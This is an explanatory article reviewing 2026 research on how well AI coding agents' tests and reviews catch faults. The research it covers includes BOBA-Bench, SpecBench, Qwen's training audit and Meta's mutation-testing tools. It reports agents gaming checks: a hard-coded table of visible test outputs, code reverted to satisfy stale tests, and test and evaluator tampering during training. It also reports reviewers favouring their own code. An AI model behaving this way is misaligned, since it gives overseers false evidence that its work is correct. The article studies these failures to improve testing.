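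The researchers planted 46 faults, each a small edit that the basic tests missed, and ran the experiment five times on each service. The table shows the average share of faults that each set of tests detected:

| Tests written by | Documents (14 faults) | Bookings (17) | Loans (15) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| A fresh session, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
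| A fresh session, from the specification and then the program | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh session with both stages detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The other 34 were ties, mostly because every approach found them. The fresh session also detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and none less often.

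The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment measured gaps in the builder's tests but couldn't show whether a new tester corrects a misreading. In the payments service, for example, a key identifies a repeated request so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The key should belong to the user, but one planted fault tied it to a single login session. The builder never tested this part, and its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the fresh session caught them six times.

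The fresh session also used about 126,000 tokens per run on top of the builder's work, and it was shown up to six small faults that its first tests had missed. The builder did not get the same token budget to extend its own tests, so part of the improvement may come from extra effort rather than a new context. The version that saw only the specification, and none of the missed faults, still found more than the builder, but it also used extra tokens.

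The comparison with GPT-5.5 has a similar problem. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000 tokens, little more than half as many as the fresh Claude session, and the two models may also differ in skill. With only one pair of models, the experiment can't separate the effects of company, ability and effort. It does show that switching to another company's model isn't enough to produce better tests.

After the runs, Sion and April found that their program couldn't run tests written to repeat over several inputs and had counted them as invalid. When they included those tests, the fresh session detected 221 of 230 possible cases, GPT-5.5 detected 200 and the builder 196. The fresh session still came first, but GPT-5.5 was now slightly ahead of the builder.

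The better tests also raised more false alarms. Even after the correction, the fresh session's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, while GPT-5.5's tests would have done so in none. Many of the mistaken tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters a computer can't encode.

Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the specification for the documents service. Fresh sessions of the same model that started from the specification flagged two of them in most runs, while GPT-5.5 flagged none.

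### Reviewers that find different errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more favourable result for using a second company's model as the reviewer, but on a different task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. Opus itself, GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models read them and listed the errors they found, without writing or running tests.

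To compare two reviews, Song divided the number of errors that both found by the number that either found. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings. Reviews by Opus and a model from another company shared 37% to 46%.

In the main comparison, a fresh Opus session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Opus sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair clearly did better, but the two models' findings were not independent. If they had been, we would expect only about 24 shared findings and about 96 errors found together.

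On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mixed pair's advantage over two Opus reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus.

The result also depended on the material. Song used a score called F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. On code, a fresh Opus session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the fresh Opus session scored 24.5%. The code result is consistent with Sion and April's, although Song didn't test whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

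Starting a fresh session made little difference in this experiment. Opus scored 28.6% overall in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the material, but the difference was not significant. The fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison changed two things. Opus reviewed the finished work in both sessions, whereas the fresh session in Konstantinou and colleagues' study did well because it had no access to the code.

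Song's measurements are weak despite its 900 sessions. A program matched reports to planted errors and could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but many Opus reviews were in English, which may have lowered Opus's score. The main comparison used one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Opus pairs found 30% to 43%.

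### How an experiment can invent a difference

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compares how well models from two companies strengthen an existing test suite. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests for several Python modules. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then received a list of small deliberate faults that those tests had missed and wrote new tests to catch them. A program checked whether the tests caught each fault, so no model judged another's work.

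The first experiment showed no clear difference between the critics after an error in the setup was corrected. A limit on reply length had cut off the wordier model without warning. This error accounted for almost all of the enormous difference in an early analysis, which had put the odds against chance at more than 10⁶⁴ to one.

The second experiment gave both critics the same starting tests. The Claude critic caught an average of 78% of the remaining faults, and the OpenAI critic's rate was about 18 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35 points. Much of this gap came from one repetition, and some came from technical failures, including more replies that were cut off. Otterson therefore treats the result as a comparison of two complete setups, not of the two companies' models alone.

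The task was also narrower than ordinary testing, because the critics were looking for known faults and their tests had to pass on the existing code. If that code was based on a misread requirement, a correct test would have failed and been discarded.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments on software seem to conflict, but they asked the second model to do different jobs:

| Experiment | Job | Sample | Measure | Result for the other company's model |
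|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sion and April | Write tests from a specification, then from the program | 46 planted faults in 3 services | Faults detected | Worse than a fresh session of the same model |
| Song | Read finished work and list errors | 150 planted errors in 30 items | Errors found by two reviews together | Better than a second review by the same model, but ability may explain it |
| Otterson, second experiment | Write tests for faults already named | 4 Python modules, 5 repetitions each | Remaining faults detected | Better, but partly because of technical failures |

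The most important difference between the studies is what they measured. Sion and April compared testers working separately, while Song measured how much a second reviewer adds. A second reviewer that is weaker alone can still find errors that the first one misses. GPT-5.5 probably didn't do this in Sion and April's experiment, since it detected no fault more often than the fresh Claude session did. But most of the faults in that experiment were easy for every tester to detect, which left little for a second model to add.

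Sion and April's experiment is the most direct evidence on writing tests from a specification, and its measurements are more reliable than Song's. It supports trying a fresh session first, with the reservation about extra effort. It is weak evidence against models from other companies in general, because it included only one. None of the three experiments included another model from the builder's own company.

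All three also used planted faults, so they can't show how often a tester repeats the builder's own misreadings. The voting studies used the models' own mistakes and found that mixing models helped more than repeating one. A team with records of its agent's past faults could run both kinds of tester on the faulty versions and count the faults each one catches, though the counts would also reflect any difference in the testers' abilities.

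## What passing tests say about unattended work

An agent that works unattended often has no second tester. It stops when its own tests pass, and the next agent or customer relies on the result. Whether those tests are good enough depends on what people use them for.

### Three uses of a test

| Use | Question | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe while debugging | What does the program do with this input? | An input that reaches the code in question |
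| Signal that the work is done | Can the agent stop? | A correct expected value for the behaviour in the request |
| Evidence for release | Can customers rely on the program? | A good chance of failing if the program is wrong |

A test can serve as a good probe and still be worthless as evidence for release. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes on some orders. The agent suspects the order form and writes a short script:

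```python
total = read_order_form("order-1207.json")["total"]
print(repr(total))                  # prints '50.00', which is text
print(delivery_fee(float(total)))   # prints 5, without a crash
```

The form sends the total as text, and Python can't compare text with a number, so converting the text to a number fixes the crash. The script was a good probe because it revealed the cause in one run. But it also ran the one order that exposes the wrong threshold, printed the wrong fee and finished without an error. A team that counted this run as a passing test before a release would be relying on a script whose output had shown the fault.

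A probe doesn't need an expected value because the agent reads the output and decides what to try next. A mistake at this stage often only wastes time. If the agent stops when a test passes, a wrong expected value can make it stop before it has fixed the fault. Tests used as evidence for release must accept correct code much more often than wrong code, as the earlier formula for a pass requires.

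### What agents put in their test files

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models from late 2025 tried to fix 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs a fixed set of tests on each finished repair. The agents had a command line and one sentence of advice about testing edge cases, so each model chose whether to write tests.

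| Model | Problems for which it wrote a test file | Problems solved | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Too few files to analyse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 problems but solved nearly as many problems as Claude Opus 4.5. The count covers only new files with typical test names, so GPT-5.2 may have tested its work in other ways, such as running the project's existing tests or trying something out with a one-line command.

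The last column compares assertions with print statements that display a value from the running program. The five models that wrote enough files to analyse produced about 44,200 such prints and 8,800 assertions. Most of the prints showed a result, an intermediate value or part of an object. A wrong value doesn't make a print fail, so the agents were largely using these files to inspect the program. Just over half of the assertions required an exact value. Another 15% to 20% checked only something basic, such as whether a result existed or had the right type. In the shop, `assert delivery_fee(50) is not None` would pass whether the fee was $0 or $5.

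The models also ran their tests more often on problems they failed to solve (6.5 times on average) than on those they solved (4.8). A long record of test runs may therefore mean only that the problem was hard.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. GPT-5.2 now wrote tests for almost every problem, but it solved 359 of the 500 both times. Gemini solved 5 fewer than before, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the intervals don't rule out real losses. Kimi's runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

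GPT-5.2 solved the same number of problems with the old and new instructions, but it solved 27 only with the new ones and 27 only with the old ones. The researchers ran each version once, so some of these results would probably have changed even with the same instructions. The number of tokens read changed more clearly. Kimi read 49% fewer when it wasn't supposed to write tests, and DeepSeek read 33% fewer.

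Agents thus seem not to need new test files as probes, since they can get much the same information in other ways. The experiment doesn't show that agents could work without running the code. It also doesn't measure how many faults the test files would have caught, so it has no bearing on whether those files would be adequate evidence for releasing the code.

### Twenty requests in a row

A benchmark that stops after one task can't show what happens after an agent wrongly decides it has finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) instead gave agents chains of 20 requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 of these chains, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. A language model wrote its specification from the tests the developers had added, and the agent never saw those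 tests.

The agent received each request in a new conversation and started from the code as it stood after the previous request. A separate program ran the hidden tests after every request but didn't show the agent the results, and the next request followed regardless of the outcome. A chain counted as complete if all of its hidden tests passed at the end. Ten models, released between May and September 2026, attempted every chain eight times.

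On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39%.

Much of this drop occurs because the chance of error accumulates over a chain of requests. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, regardless of what came before, will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In BOBA-Bench, just under 40% of attempts completed the whole chain without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% figure is higher because it includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and later fixed it.

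The two headline figures therefore don't show that an unnoticed mistake makes later work worse. A more controlled comparison does. Cuadron and Gupta took cases in which a model had wrongly submitted a request as complete and gave it the next request. They also gave it the same next request starting from the developers' correct code. The table shows how often the model failed the new request's own tests:

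| Model | Starting from the developers' code | Starting from its own unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clear. The damage came from the mistake, not from an agent having written the code. When all the earlier requests had passed the hidden tests, models did only about 1 percentage point worse on average on their own code than on the developers'.

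Agents also rarely repaired old mistakes. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again. After 18% of requests, the only failures were left over from earlier requests, while 9% of requests added a new failure.

A model re-ran the doubtful cases and classified 795 of the 4,787 requests with a new failure (17%) as benchmark errors, because the hidden tests contradicted the specification or required more than it did. No person has yet reviewed the specifications. Many of the projects are small, so the rates may not apply to a large commercial program.

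### Tests that passed before a mistake

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When the last thing an agent saw was a successful run, the submission still failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of failures followed a successful run, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for the remaining submissions, so seeing the tests pass reduced the chance of a missed fault by less than one percentage point.

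This is a correlation, and agents may have had trouble getting a clean run mainly on certain kinds of request. It also doesn't measure what testing contributed earlier in the session. An agent may have used its tests to find and fix several faults before submitting, and the 8.6% might have been much higher without those tests. The comparison shows only that the final pass adds very little to what we already know from the agent's decision to submit.

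One chain, from a library for building command-line programs, shows how passing tests can mislead. In request 8, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are markers that programmers can attach to a function. Two of them could each turn the function into a command on their own. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw in the project's history that the decorators had only just been added and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them, and all 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed. But the two decorators no longer worked alone, and two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

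In another chain, Fable 5 broke correct code to make old tests pass. Two early requests had removed a colon from a program's output, but two of the project's old tests were fault-enforcing and still expected it. While working on something unrelated, the agent noticed that these tests failed and confirmed that they had failed before it started. It then put the colon back so that every visible test passed, which undid work the same model had completed two requests earlier.

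Agents sometimes saw a relevant test fail and submitted their work anyway. In a sample of 300 missed faults from an earlier version of the experiment, at least 43 agents had run a test that later failed in the hidden check, and their last mention of that test still reported a failure.

BOBA-Bench may underrate agents that keep their tests. Its instructions told agents not to modify tests, and many of the successful runs used the project's existing suite or a temporary script. In ordinary work, an agent could have left tests of the markers for the next session to run. Cuadron and Gupta have some evidence that this would help. When they left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, the share of next requests that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 completed rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Those tests also revealed names and conventions that the agent needed, so preventing old faults from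 returning may account for only part of the gain.

### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could review each submission before the next request begins. To test this, each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. The wrong ones came from failed requests in the chains, and each was paired with a correct one from the same model. Reviewers could write and run tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

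The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the right ones. If 20% of all implementations were wrong, about 17% of those it approved would still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong implementations but rejected 58% of the right ones, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the code was correct.

These mistakes were hard to catch because the builders had already submitted the code as complete. A reviewer would probably do better on a builder's ordinary first drafts. The results still apply when a team most needs help, which is when an agent submits faulty code as complete.

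Each of the three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they seem to have favoured familiar code whether or not it was correct.

Different models also tended to fail at the same points in the chains. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failure was on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their failures were unrelated. Faulty hidden tests could explain some of this overlap, but it fits the earlier evidence that changing the model removes only some shared mistakes.

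### When a pass makes the code look worse

Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the specification alone. They ran the suites on the developers' correct code and on wrong implementations that the same model had produced. This makes it possible to estimate both rates in the formula for a pass. The last column assumes that 20% of changes are wrong before anyone runs the tests, and the brackets give 95% intervals:

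| Model | Right code that passes | Wrong code that passes | Projects with wrong code | Chance that a passing change is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% (47.9–63.7) | 87.0% (71.1–99.0) | 7 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% (23.4–37.0) | 49.2% (21.7–76.7) | 10 | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% (28.7–42.5) | 31.5% (7.3–57.5) | 8 | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% (35.0–49.6) | 16.5% (2.5–33.0) | 20 | 9% |

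Fable 5's tests passed 56% of correct code and 87% of incorrect code. If 20 of 100 changes were wrong, about 17 of those would pass, along with about 45 of the 80 correct ones. A change that passed would then have a 28% chance of being wrong, up from 20% before testing. A pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by about 0.64.

That estimate is too weak to act on. The incorrect code came from only seven projects, while the correct code came from the whole collection, so the two rates come from different sets of requests. The tests may have been easier to pass in those seven projects for reasons unrelated to the faults. Developers wrote the correct code, but the model wrote the incorrect code, which may have followed the same conventions as its tests. The intervals account for chance within each group but not for these differences between the groups.

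The rate at which suites reject correct code is more solid and still troubling. For all four models, suites written from a specification rejected correct code in roughly half of cases or more, so a failure from such a suite is often a false alarm. Sion and April's fresh sessions had a similar problem when they required behaviour that the specification left open.

### One message from outside

In a further experiment, each request that left a hidden test failing, except the last in the chain, led to a short message to the agent. It reported that outside verification had failed and asked for a repair, without identifying the fault. The agent had one attempt, in a new conversation, before the next request arrived. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%:

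| Model | No message | One message and one repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% |

Each figure comes from one attempt per chain. The gains for the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

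The improvement came from the information in the message. In a related experiment, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message did not reduce failures on the next request. When the researchers named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes in one attempt, compared with 17% after the general message. After four rounds of the general message, it had repaired 29%.

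The hidden tests supplied these verdicts, so they were as reliable as the benchmark itself. A real tester will raise false alarms, and an agent can break correct code when it tries to fix it. With one false alarm for every ten correct results, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs broke working code, depending on the model. An outside check is still worth having at that rate.

### When a test becomes the target

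Repeated editing can make the final pass weaker evidence even if the agent doesn't change the tests. Suppose 70 of 100 wrong drafts fail a test suite, so *b*, the share of wrong code that passes, is 0.3. The agent then edits those 70 until they pass. If the edits correct half of them and the other 35 pass but are still wrong, then 65 of the 100 programs are now wrong and passing, including the 30 that passed at first.

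This can happen even if the shop's owner wrote every test and got every expected value right. Suppose the tests cover orders of $20, $50 and $80. This function passes all three:

```python
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    return {20: 5, 50: 0, 80: 0}.get(order_total, 5)
```

A customer who spends $60 pays $5 for delivery, although the order should ship free. The owner's tests did not depend on how the agent read the requirement, but the agent could see them and fit the code to them. A held-out test of a $60 order would expose the fault.

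Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this problem on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system's kernel. Each task has a specification and two test suites. The visible suite checks features one at a time, and the agent can run it as often as it likes. The held-out suite combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both at once. The measure is a simple difference:

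gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A reference program passes both the visible and the held-out tests for every task, so a gap of zero between the two scores is possible. The agents, mainly GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models with downloadable weights, passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely.

The gap grew with program size, measured by the length of the reference version. For every tenfold increase in length, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The paper's summary rounds this to 28 and presents it as how the gap grows in general, but the gap in typical runs may not grow at the same rate. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points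 for those over 25,000.

The most extreme example resembles the delivery table above. Codex had to write a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, but it produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the table and discarded the compiler.

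Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which suggests that the agents were gaming the tests. But combining features is also harder than building them one at a time, and the measure can't separate the two causes. The cause matters less for a release decision, because the visible score is too high either way.

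Adding harder visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When the visible suite included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. More attempts didn't reliably help either. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so models from late 2026 would probably do better than the ones in this experiment.

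Careful supervision doesn't remove the problem. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, with a respected public suite of more than 900 test programs to check its work. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The public suite checked that valid programs ran properly, but nobody had used it to check whether invalid ones produced an error.

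### Changing the tests to get a pass

An agent can also tamper with the check by changing the tests, or the program that runs them, so that passing no longer depends on the work. The weakened assertions and edited CI files described earlier had this effect, whether or not the agent intended it.

When developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, they strengthen whatever behaviour led to a pass. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used automated reviews to look for risky behaviour in one of its own models on training tasks. The model altered the tests in 3.7% of runs, altered the evaluation program in 8.3%, and fitted its code too closely to the visible tests in 30%. These rates come from one internal model during training, so they don't show how often finished products do the same.

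In that protected setup, runs in which the model altered tests succeeded less often, solving 47% of their tasks compared with 60% overall. The model may have altered tests mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, so the difference doesn't show that tampering made success less likely.

The team then filtered out unsuitable tasks and monitored the agent's actions as well as its final result. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved through illegitimate shortcuts, including looking up existing solutions, fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both shares refer to the same set of tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and someone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the model had become worse.

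## How to measure whether a test suite would catch a fault

A pass rate describes the code and the tests together, so it can't show how good the tests are. For that, a team needs the chance that the suite fails when the code is wrong. Earlier, *b* stood for the chance that a suite passes wrong code, so the quantity wanted is 1 − *b*. Call it the detection rate, *d*. If each wrong program has one fault, then:

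*d* = Σ *w*(*f*) *s*(*f*)

The sum is over every fault *f* the builder might make. The weight *w*(*f*) is the share of the builder's wrong programs that have this fault, and *s*(*f*) is 1 if the fault makes at least one test fail and 0 if all the tests pass.

Suppose an agent writes ten faulty versions of the delivery function. Six use `>` instead of `>=`, three charge $6 instead of $5, and one reverses the comparison. A suite that tests orders of $20 and $80 catches the last four, so *d* is 0.4. A suite that always fails would have a *d* of 1, so the team also has to check how often the tests reject correct code.

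Nobody knows *w*(*f*) for code that an agent hasn't written yet, so teams use stand-ins. Coverage doesn't use faults, mutation testing uses artificial ones, and replay uses faults from the project's past.

### Coverage

Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision instead. These two tests have full coverage of the delivery function by both measures:

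```python
def test_small_order():
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5

def test_large_order():
    assert delivery_fee(80) == 0
```

The test with the $80 order runs the comparison and `return 0`, and the test with the $20 order runs the comparison and `return 5`. Both tests pass even though the function wrongly charges $5 on a $50 order. Coverage is 100%, and it would be the same if the tests called the function without checking the result.

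Low coverage is more informative, because tests can't check a line they never run. In one project that Otterson examined, the existing tests detected none of the 255 faults deliberately added to a module, because no test loaded it. A coverage report would have shown this.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes reported in 2014 that, for tests written by people, most of the relationship disappeared when they compared suites of the same size. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied the question using more than 100,000 model-written tests for the 318 Java methods from their study of copying. Each of eleven models wrote one suite from the faulty version of each method and another from the corrected version. Two of the models did this both with and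 without extended reasoning.

When the models worked from correct code, those whose test suites had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the real faults. The correlation was 0.86, but across only 13 points, one for each model and setting. Among samples of suites from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. When the models worked from faulty code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. The number of tests in a suite was also a poor predictor of how many faults it detected.

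So coverage helped to rank models, perhaps because models whose tests reach more branches also tend to write better assertions. But most teams want to know whether one agent's suite is good enough to test code that may be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues found coverage of very little use for that.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the fraction of mutants that make a test fail.

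Here are six mutants of the correct delivery function, which uses `>=`, and two suites with two tests each. The first suite tests orders of $20 and $80, and the second tests orders of $49 and $50. Every test expects the correct fee.

| Change to the correct function | Tests at $20 and $80 | Tests at $49 and $50 |
|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | Missed | Detected |
| `>= 50` becomes `< 50` | Detected | Detected |
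| `>= 50` becomes `>= 51` | Missed | Detected |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 49` | Missed | Detected |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Detected | Detected |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | Detected | Detected |
| Mutation score | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Both suites have 100% coverage, but only the second would fail if somebody moved the threshold. The list also shows a programmer which tests to add, since all three missed mutants change the fee near $50.

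The score differs from the detection rate because it gives every mutant the same weight. The first suite scores 50%, but it caught only 40% of the agent's faults in the earlier example, where the wrong comparison was the most common mistake. Mutants also can't represent every mistake. If the agent forgot to write any code for coupons, there is none to alter, so a suite that never uses a coupon can still score 100%.

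### Mutants that no test can detect

Some changes to a program don't affect its behaviour. If every price in the shop is a whole number of dollars, `order_total > 49` gives the same fee as `order_total >= 50` on every order. Testers call such a change an equivalent mutant. If the tool added it to the table, the second suite would score 6 of 7, and no further test could raise the score.

No program can recognize every equivalent mutant, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is impossible in general. Researchers therefore use approximations. Charoosaei and colleagues kept only faults that a model could expose with a new test. This filter removes equivalent mutants, but it also removes real faults too subtle for the model to expose.

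### When the code is already wrong

Mutation testing measures a suite against the present program, so it has no way to detect that the program itself is wrong. Suppose the tool starts from the agent's faulty function, with `> 50`, and makes the same kinds of change. A third suite enforces the fault by requiring a $5 fee at $50 and free delivery at $51:

| Suite | Mutants of the correct function detected | Mutants of the faulty function detected |
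|---|---|---|
| Correct fees at $20 and $80 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Correct fees at $49 and $50 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6, after the tool discards the $50 test |
| A $5 fee at $50 and no fee at $51 | Not usable, because the $50 test fails | 6 of 6 |

The suite with the wrong fee gets a perfect score on the faulty function. One of the six mutants it detects changes `>` to `>=`, which corrects the function. The better suite loses its most valuable test because that test fails on the faulty function, and mutation tools need tests that pass on the unmodified program. Without that requirement, a test that already failed would seem to detect every mutant.

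Zhao and colleagues left mutation scores out of their analysis of faulty code for this reason. On correct code, mutation scores followed a similar pattern to coverage. They correlated at 0.86 with real faults detected when the researchers compared models, but only weakly among suites from the same model. Böckeler's comparison of test-driven and other suites also relied on mutation scores, so it measured how well the tests detected changes to each program's existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was correct.

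### How Meta uses mutants to write tests

For decades, mutation testing was mostly a research method. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) attributes this to the resources needed to run so many mutants, the work wasted on equivalent ones, and the many mutants that look nothing like real mistakes. Meta's tool, ACH, makes fewer mutants and targets a particular concern, such as a message reaching the wrong people.

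*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that uses three agents. The first reads about a past privacy fault and inserts a similar one into a piece of code, creating a mutant. If the existing tests still pass, the second judges whether the mutant behaves the same as the original. If it doesn't, the third writes a test meant to pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs the test on both to confirm that it does.

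In late 2024, Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from Meta's apps and devices. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. The second agent classified 4,660 of them as real changes, and ACH wrote 571 tests that each caught at least one. Nearly half of these tests (277) ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them. An older Meta tool that aims for coverage wrote tests for six times as many classes but detected only 2.4% of the mutants. ACH detected 15%, but unlike the older tool, it was given the mutants.

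Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant. The acceptance rate shows that the engineers found most of the tests useful, but nobody measured how many later faults the tests caught.

At first, the equivalence judge found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Of 381 mutants that people checked by hand, 93 contained no new fault, only a comment announcing one. Once a program removed such comments and any identical copies, the combined filter found 96% of the equivalent mutants.

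ACH has the limit described above because its instructions call the existing code the "original correct class" and every test has to pass on that code. If the code already leaks messages, ACH can write a test that requires the leak.

### Tests that should fail on a new change

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Meta system, which looks for tests that fail on a proposed change. It treats the version before the change as the reference. In the more successful of its two methods, a model reads the change, infers its purpose and lists ways it could have gone wrong. The model inserts those faults into the old version to create mutants, then writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the mutants. The system runs these tests on the proposed change, and any failure indicates a possible fault.

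If a colleague changed the shop's `>=` to `>`, a test of a $50 order would pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The test would also fail if the owner had deliberately raised the threshold to $60, so someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is intended. Becker and colleagues took 41 such failures to the engineers responsible. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

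The 41 cases came from changes that another program had flagged as risky, and they had already passed through filters, so the success rate of about one in five doesn't apply to ordinary changes. The method also can't find a fault that both versions share. If the shop had charged $5 on a $50 order from the start, the old version would be wrong too.

### What feedback from mutants adds

Otterson's second experiment, described earlier in the comparison of critics, also estimates how much an agent improves its tests when it sees the mutants they missed. Otterson published the plan before running the experiment and gave each critic up to four rounds.

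The Claude critic caught an average of 78% of the missed mutants (95% interval, 59% to 94%). The result depended heavily on the module. The critic caught 99% in one module, while in another it caught 5 of the 10 remaining mutants in every repetition. Each additional mutant caught cost about 2.4 cents in model fees.

The starting suites varied too. For one module with 69 mutants, the same model with the same instructions wrote one suite that caught 29 and another that caught 45. A team that measures one suite from its agent therefore learns little about the next one.

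The 78% may be an underestimate, since Otterson didn't remove equivalent mutants. But the critic had seen the mutants used to compute the score, so the 78% doesn't measure how well the improved suite catches other faults. To estimate that, a team would have to keep some mutants hidden from the critic.

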